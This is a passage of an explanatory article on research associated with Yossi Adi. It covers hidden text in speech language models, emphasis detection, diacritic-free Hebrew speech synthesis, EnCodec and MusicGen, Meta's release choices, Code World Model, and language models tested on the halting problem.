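In a model with 3 billion weights, the top candidates were speech units in the first layers, mostly text in layers 2 to 25, and speech units again in the last few. The written form of a spoken word was among the top ten candidates in at least one layer for 62% of the words in a set of short factual prompts and 72% of those in natural recordings, although nobody had trained the model to transcribe. After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" appeared, although the speaker hadn't said it.

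The effect needed both a text model as the starting point and interleaved training. In the team's own controlled versions, recovery was 49% with both, 4% without interleaving and 2% when training started from random weights. Too much interleaving also removed the effect, with recovery falling to 3% when five-sixths of the training data was interleaved.

Models with more of this hidden transcription also scored higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70). The team noted that this doesn't show that the transcription causes the knowledge, or even that the models use it. They also found the text in two further checks that used other decoding methods.

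### What remains of doing without text

Each step from 2023 onwards raised the scores by adding more text. The finished models can still take in and produce speech, but a language without writing has no text model to start from and no transcripts to interleave. All these models learned English, and none of the studies tested whether an English text model helps with a language that has little text. For such languages, the 2021 design remains the relevant one, and it did only a little better than guessing on grammar. Even the 2021 team needed an English recogniser to compare its systems, though not to train them.

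Recent work by others suggests the same. In *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) trained a model to predict each word as text just before speaking it. They measured how well a separate text model could predict the transcribed output. Their model's output scored 58.9, compared with 151.7 for a speech-only model of the same size (lower is better). Interleaving did no better than speech alone in their test, which conflicts with the Jerusalem results, possibly because the data and measures differed.

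The other reason to skip text was to keep tone and emphasis. Sternberg and colleagues left open whether a model that passes through text internally gets worse at handling them, and called this a key question.

### Which word did the speaker stress?

The meaning of "I didn't say she stole the money" depends on whether the speaker stresses "I" or "she". For *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) had a professional actor record sentences like this with different stress patterns, then asked models to choose between two possible meanings. Most of the models were text models with an audio encoder attached, a different design from models that predict speech units.

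People chose correctly 92.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 77.5% and GPT-4o's audio version 68.8%, while several open models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The newest of these models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Most of the difficulty was in detecting which words were stressed. Gemini found 75% of the stressed words, but only 36% of the words it picked were actually stressed. When the team gave the text version of GPT-4o a correct transcript with the stressed words marked, it scored 86.2%. With automatic transcripts and stress marks, it still scored 83.4%, better than any existing model that worked directly from audio. This counts against the argument that models must process sound to understand emphasis.

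The team narrowed the gap by generating about 17,000 synthetic clips and fine-tuning an open model on them. The model's score rose from 53.2% to 86.2%, and it scored 87.6% on a second set of recordings by four speakers. Its ordinary speech recognition did not get worse. A model with this design can therefore learn to recognize stress if its training data requires it. The tests cover only English and a few voices.

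### Hebrew without vowel marks

Written Hebrew is plentiful, but it leaves out much of the pronunciation. Most vowels appear as small marks around the letters, and modern writers nearly always omit them. The same four letters can spell *matana*, "gift", or *matne*, "conditioning", and a reader has to tell which from context. Speech synthesisers usually rely on a separate program to restore the marks first. *Restoring Hebrew Diacritics Without a Dictionary* (Gershuni and Pinter, 2021) presents one such program, but any mistake it makes ends up in the speech.

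A synthesiser could instead learn pronunciation from context if it had enough recordings, but public collections of Hebrew speech used to be tiny. In *HebDB*, Turetzky, Tal and colleagues (2024) released 2,584 hours of speech from five podcasts and from testimonies of Second World War survivors. Removing silence, music and noise left about 1,690 hours.

The transcripts came from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which gets about 27% of words wrong on a standard Hebrew test. The team used a second model to score how well each transcript matched its recording, and dropped the worst 13%. They then trained a recogniser with 95 million weights on the rest. Combined with a separate language model, it had an error rate of 33.6%, about the same as a Whisper model eight times its size. Without the language model, the rate was 41.0%.

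Roth, Turetzky and Adi combined HebDB with another large collection, *ivrit.ai* (2023), to get about 4,500 hours of speech for *A Language Modeling Approach to Diacritic-Free Hebrew TTS* (2024). Their synthesiser takes text without diacritics, split into word pieces, and a three-second sample of the voice to imitate. Like MusicGen, it predicts the codes of a neural audio codec.

Native speakers rated the new system's accuracy at 4.44 out of 5, against 3.79 and 2.35 for two systems that restore the vowel marks. For naturalness, the ratings were 4.17, 3.44 and 2.51. In an automatic check, word error rates were almost the same for the new system and the better of the other two, at 19% and 20%. The check used Whisper, which writes Hebrew without vowel marks, so a mispronounced word can still produce a perfect transcript.

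The older systems had learned from 30 hours of Hebrew or less, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of dropping the marks from that of having far more data. The two are connected, since restoring marks across thousands of hours of automatic transcripts would add errors. Word pieces clearly helped. In a separate listening test, a version that read the text letter by letter scored 2.6 for accuracy, against 3.8 with word pieces.

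## What has he helped to build for music, sound and computer code?

The 2021 speech units drop the speaker's voice, so they would be of little use for music, where the exact sound matters. MusicGen instead uses the codes of a neural audio codec. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) presented a codec called EnCodec. Adi was one of the paper's four authors, all of them at FAIR.

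### How EnCodec compresses sound

EnCodec has three parts, which the team trained together.

1. **Encoder.** It turns every 320 samples of the waveform into a list of numbers, called a frame. At 24,000 samples a second, this gives 75 frames a second.
2. **Quantiser.** It has several codebooks, each with 1,024 ready-made lists. It finds the entry in the first codebook that is nearest to the frame, records the entry's position and subtracts the entry from the frame. The second codebook encodes what is left over, the third encodes what the second missed, and so on.
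3. **Decoder.** It adds up the chosen entries and turns the sum back into sound.

Suppose a frame were just the number 6.83, the first codebook held whole numbers and the second held tenths. The quantiser would pick 7 from the first codebook, leaving an error of −0.17. It would then pick −0.2 from the second, leaving 0.03. The decoder would receive 7 − 0.2 = 6.8.

A position among 1,024 entries takes 10 bits to write down, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. With eight codebooks, the bit rate is

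$$75 \text{ frames} \times 8 \text{ codebooks} \times 10 \text{ bits} = 6{,}000 \text{ bits per second},$$

or 6 kbps. The same recording without compression, at 16 bits a sample, takes 384 kbps, or 64 times as much. Each frame gets 80 bits, so a single codebook with the same range would need $2^{80}$ entries. The eight codebooks have only 8,192 between them. Using fewer codebooks lowers the bit rate, and one model can work at several rates because the team varied the number of codebooks during training.

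In the listening tests, people rated clips from 1 to 100. At 6 kbps, EnCodec scored 83.1 on clean speech, compared with 66.2 for Google's Lyra v2 and 30.1 for Opus, a widely used standard. For stereo music, EnCodec at 6 kbps did as well as MP3 at 64 kbps. The team reported better results than the baselines "across all evaluated settings", which is true at equal bit rates. But they tested EVS, a codec for phone calls, only at 9.6 kbps, where it scored 80.0 on noisy speech, and EnCodec needed 12 kbps to match that score.

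The codes are also partly predictable, so a small language model that predicted them reduced the 6 kbps stream to about 4.1 kbps with no further loss of quality. A network that predicts the codes of existing recordings can also generate codes for new ones. Kreuk, Adi and colleagues used this in AudioGen (2022) to make everyday sounds from written descriptions.

### How MusicGen turns a prompt into music

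Copet, Kreuk and colleagues applied the idea to music in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023). Their model, MusicGen, uses a version of EnCodec with 50 frames a second and four codebooks, so 30 seconds of music is 1,500 frames, or 6,000 codes.

A separate language model first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which MusicGen takes in at every step. MusicGen then gives a score to every code that could come next. To make the music follow the prompt more closely, the program computes the scores with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

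$$s = s_{\text{none}} + 3\,(s_{\text{prompt}} - s_{\text{none}}).$$

The program then picks the next code much as the speech models pick the next unit, but it chooses from only the 250 most likely codes. EnCodec's decoder then turns the finished sequence into sound.

Generating the codes one at a time takes 6,000 steps. Predicting all four codes of a frame together takes only 1,500, but the codes depend on each other. For example, the first code might equally well be A or B, where A needs the correction *a* and B needs *b*. A model that picks the code and the correction independently mismatches them half the time.

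MusicGen staggers the codebooks instead:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook 1 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
| Codebook 2 | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
| Codebook 3 | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
| Codebook 4 | – | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |

The model still predicts four codes per step, but each belongs to a different frame. When it predicts the second code of frame 1, it already has the first. Thirty seconds of music takes 1,503 steps. However, the model has to start each frame before the previous one is complete, a drawback that *Stack-and-Delay* (2023) tries to address.

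Listeners gave the staggered version 79.7 out of 100 for quality, the same as the version with 6,000 steps. The version that predicted whole frames at once scored 72.2.

A user can also supply a tune, for example by humming it. The program keeps only the strongest pitch at each moment, because in early trials keeping more detail often led the model to reproduce the original recording.

In the 2023 listening tests, the largest MusicGen model scored 84.8 for quality, ahead of Google's MusicLM (80.5) and the open model Riffusion (79.3). It was level with MusicLM on how well the music fitted the prompt. The comparison used only 40 instrumental examples. On the team's own test set, listeners preferred the version with 1.5 billion weights to the one with 3.3 billion. All these systems are now several generations old.

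### Predicting codes or removing noise?

MusicGen is autoregressive, which means that it generates a sequence in order, each step depending on the ones before. Many other music generators use flow matching, which works on the whole clip at once. In training, a program mixes the frames of a real clip, $y_1$, with random noise, $y_0$:

$$y_\tau = (1-\tau)\,y_0 + \tau\,y_1, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1.$$

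The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction from noise to music, $y_1 - y_0$. To generate a clip, it starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the predicted direction.

Published music-generation systems differ in training data and size as well as method, so comparing them shows little about the effect of the method. Tal, Kreuk and Adi (2025), in *Auto-Regressive vs Flow-Matching*, trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same 20,000 hours of music, with the same codec and about 400 million weights each.

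| Test | Autoregressive | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference music (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Overlap with the requested chords | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Similarity to the requested melody | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Filling a gap: smoothness, rated out of 10 | 7.57 | 8.11 |
| Filling a gap: fit with the surrounding music, rated out of 10 | 7.22 | 7.93 |
| Ten-second clips per second, in batches of 256 | 6.5 | about 3.5 |

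The autoregressive model followed chords and melodies better, although it can't look ahead. Flow matching was better at replacing a missing passage, and was faster for small batches and for clips longer than about 20 seconds. Using fewer steps makes it faster still, but with only ten steps its output's distance from the reference music rose to 4.16.

Tal and colleagues saw a slight advantage for the autoregressive model in overall quality, based on automatic scores. In the gap-filling test, the autoregressive model also did better on the automatic distance score, but listeners disagreed with that result. The team had also noticed glitches in the audio that the automatic scores did not reflect, so it seems safer to call overall quality a tie.

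Some newer systems use both methods. *YuE2* (2026) describes a model that predicts a plan of the song autoregressively and produces the sound by flow matching. Its developers trained it on about 346,000 hours of music, roughly 17 times as much as was used to train MusicGen.

### What Meta published and what it withheld

Meta published MusicGen's code and trained models. Copet and colleagues argued in their paper that open research can give everyone equal access to such models, and that controls like the melody input could make them useful to amateurs and professionals. They trained MusicGen on licensed music, mostly from the stock libraries Shutterstock and Pond5.

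The main objection, which the same paper concedes is an open problem, is that generative models "can represent an unfair competition for artists". Equal access doesn't solve it, because a musician who loses commissions to cheap generated music gains little from being able to generate it too. The licences address a different complaint, that developers train on music without permission. Publication is also hard to reverse, because Meta can't withdraw copies people already have.

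By contrast, Meta withheld the code and the model for Voicebox, a speech generator that it also announced in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse. *Joint Audio and Symbolic Conditioning for Temporally Controlled Text-to-Music Generation* (Tal, Ziv and colleagues, 2024) describes Voicebox as a flow-matching model for multilingual speech. It can imitate a voice from a short sample. On Adi's publication list, the MusicGen entry links to code and a demo, while the Voicebox entry links only to the paper and samples.

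The risk of impersonation is a good reason for caution, but withholding a model also stops outside researchers from checking the results or testing detectors on it, and protects people only until someone else releases a similar model. Adi's laboratory in Jerusalem has since published code for its Hebrew synthesiser, which can also imitate voices. That system covers one language and was built with far fewer resources, so publishing its code is not necessarily inconsistent with withholding Voicebox. Meta made the decisions about both MusicGen and Voicebox, and Adi doesn't seem to have commented publicly on either.

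### Learning what a program does

Adi was also one of many contributors to Code Llama, a family of code-writing models that Meta released in 2023. Such models learn mainly from the text of programs, which shows what code looks like but not what happens when it runs. In September 2025, a large FAIR team that included Adi released Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), a language model with 32 billion weights that also learned from records of programs running.

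Take a short function from the paper. It receives two numbers, `a` and `b`, sets `y` to `a`, and then, for each `i` from 0 to `b` − 1, adds `y` times `i` to `y`. For `a` = 1 and `b` = 3, a record of the run contains these changes:

| Point in the run | `i` | `y` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | – | 1 |
| After the first pass | 0 | 1 + 1×0 = 1 |
| After the second pass | 1 | 1 + 1×1 = 2 |
| After the third pass | 2 | 2 + 2×2 = 6 |

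In training, Code World Model (CWM) is given code and has to predict each line that runs and the values of the variables afterwards. The team recorded these steps for more than 120 million Python functions. They also recorded 3 million attempts by software agents to fix bugs or add missing code, including failed attempts, so that the model would learn how a computer responds to commands.

To find out what each kind of data contributed, the team trained smaller models with 8 billion weights. Adding the records of running programs raised their accuracy at predicting a short function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. It did not help them fix real bugs on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where their score went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding the agents' recordings raised that score to 22.1%.

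Meta released CWM's weights for noncommercial research after an assessment concluded that the model was unlikely to add to the catastrophic risks from models already available.

### Checking code without running it

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to work through examples much as programmers often do by hand before submitting a solution. They had another language model rewrite records of running programs as plain-English explanations, and threw out every explanation that reached the wrong output. They trained the models on the remaining explanations, then had them predict the output of contest programs, with a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

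The team tried two uses for this skill. In the first, the model writes several solutions to a problem, predicts what each would print on the example tests in the problem statement, and submits the one that seems to pass the most. The reported gain over ordinary solving is 2 to 8 percentage points in the results section, but at most 5.5 in the introduction.

In the second, the model writes one solution, predicts its output on the tests, and then either submits it or rewrites it, for up to ten rounds. These are the shares of problems solved by versions of CWM on two sets of contest problems:

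| Version | CodeContests (282 problems) | LiveCodeBench subset (287 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| CWM as released | 49.0% | 57.4% |
| With extra training on contest problems | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| With predicted test results | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| With real test results | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Most of the improvement over the released model came from the extra contest training. Predicted test results added 2.4 points on the first set and 1.3 on the second, about half of what real test results added. Maimon and colleagues call the remaining gap relatively small. That is fair if the gap is measured against all problems, but less so if it is measured against the gain from real test results.

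Without the training, the same rounds of prediction and rewriting lowered scores on the first set, by 4.8 points for the released CWM and by 10.6 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The team saw that these models predicted the outputs poorly and did not use the feedback.

Contest programs usually run in seconds, so there is little practical reason to predict their output. The method would be more useful for programs that take hours to run or can't run at all, which the team gives as its motivation. But they tested only single-file contest problems, and the models still have trouble with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

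### When less reasoning works better

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Don't Overthink it*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared a model's attempts on four mathematics and reasoning benchmarks and found that shorter chains were more often correct, although developers often assume that longer chains give better answers. The shorter chains also contained fewer changes of direction.

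This suggests starting several attempts in parallel, stopping when the first few finish, and taking a vote among those. At every computing budget the team tried, a vote among the first three finished attempts beat a vote among all the attempts.

The team also fine-tuned a model on short chains of reasoning, and it became both faster and more accurate. This suggests that the length or style of the reasoning itself affects performance, although a model probably also writes more after it has made a mistake. For contest code, Maimon and colleagues found that choosing a solution by its predicted test results worked better than choosing the shortest response.

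### Will this program ever stop?

A program with a faulty loop can run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Verification tools can still settle many cases. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can too. Adi supervised the work with Peter O'Hearn of FAIR and University College London.

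The team used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. About two-thirds of the programs always stop. For the others, a full answer includes a "witness", a graph of an endless path through the program, which a separate tool checks. The scoring punishes mistakes heavily:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program always stops | +2 |
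| Correctly says that it can run forever, with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly says that it can run forever, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says that it can run forever | −16 |
| Wrongly says that it always stops | −32 |

If a model is right with probability $p$, answering "always stops" has a higher expected score than "unknown" only when $2p > 32(1-p)$, which means $p$ must be above $16/17$ (about 94%). The team therefore sampled ten answers for each program and counted any disagreement as "unknown". This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 225 to 2,895.

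GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind the winning tool, PROTON. CWM scored 3,129, just below the competition's second-placed tool. The team ran these language models, all from 2025, outside the competition, and they used much more computation than the tools.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, its witness was valid only 41% of the time, compared with 31% for CWM. This had a limited effect on the scores because correct "always stops" answers need no witness and account for about four-fifths of the available points, before the competition's weighting by type of program. An engineer who needs a guarantee would still have to use a verification tool.

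The format of the witness may be part of the difficulty. For 40 short programs, the team asked instead for a formula describing every input that makes the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude got 87% of these exactly right, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 programs whose conditions involved squares or products, it got 77%.

Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. The competition's programs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But renaming the functions and variables did not change the results, so simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation.
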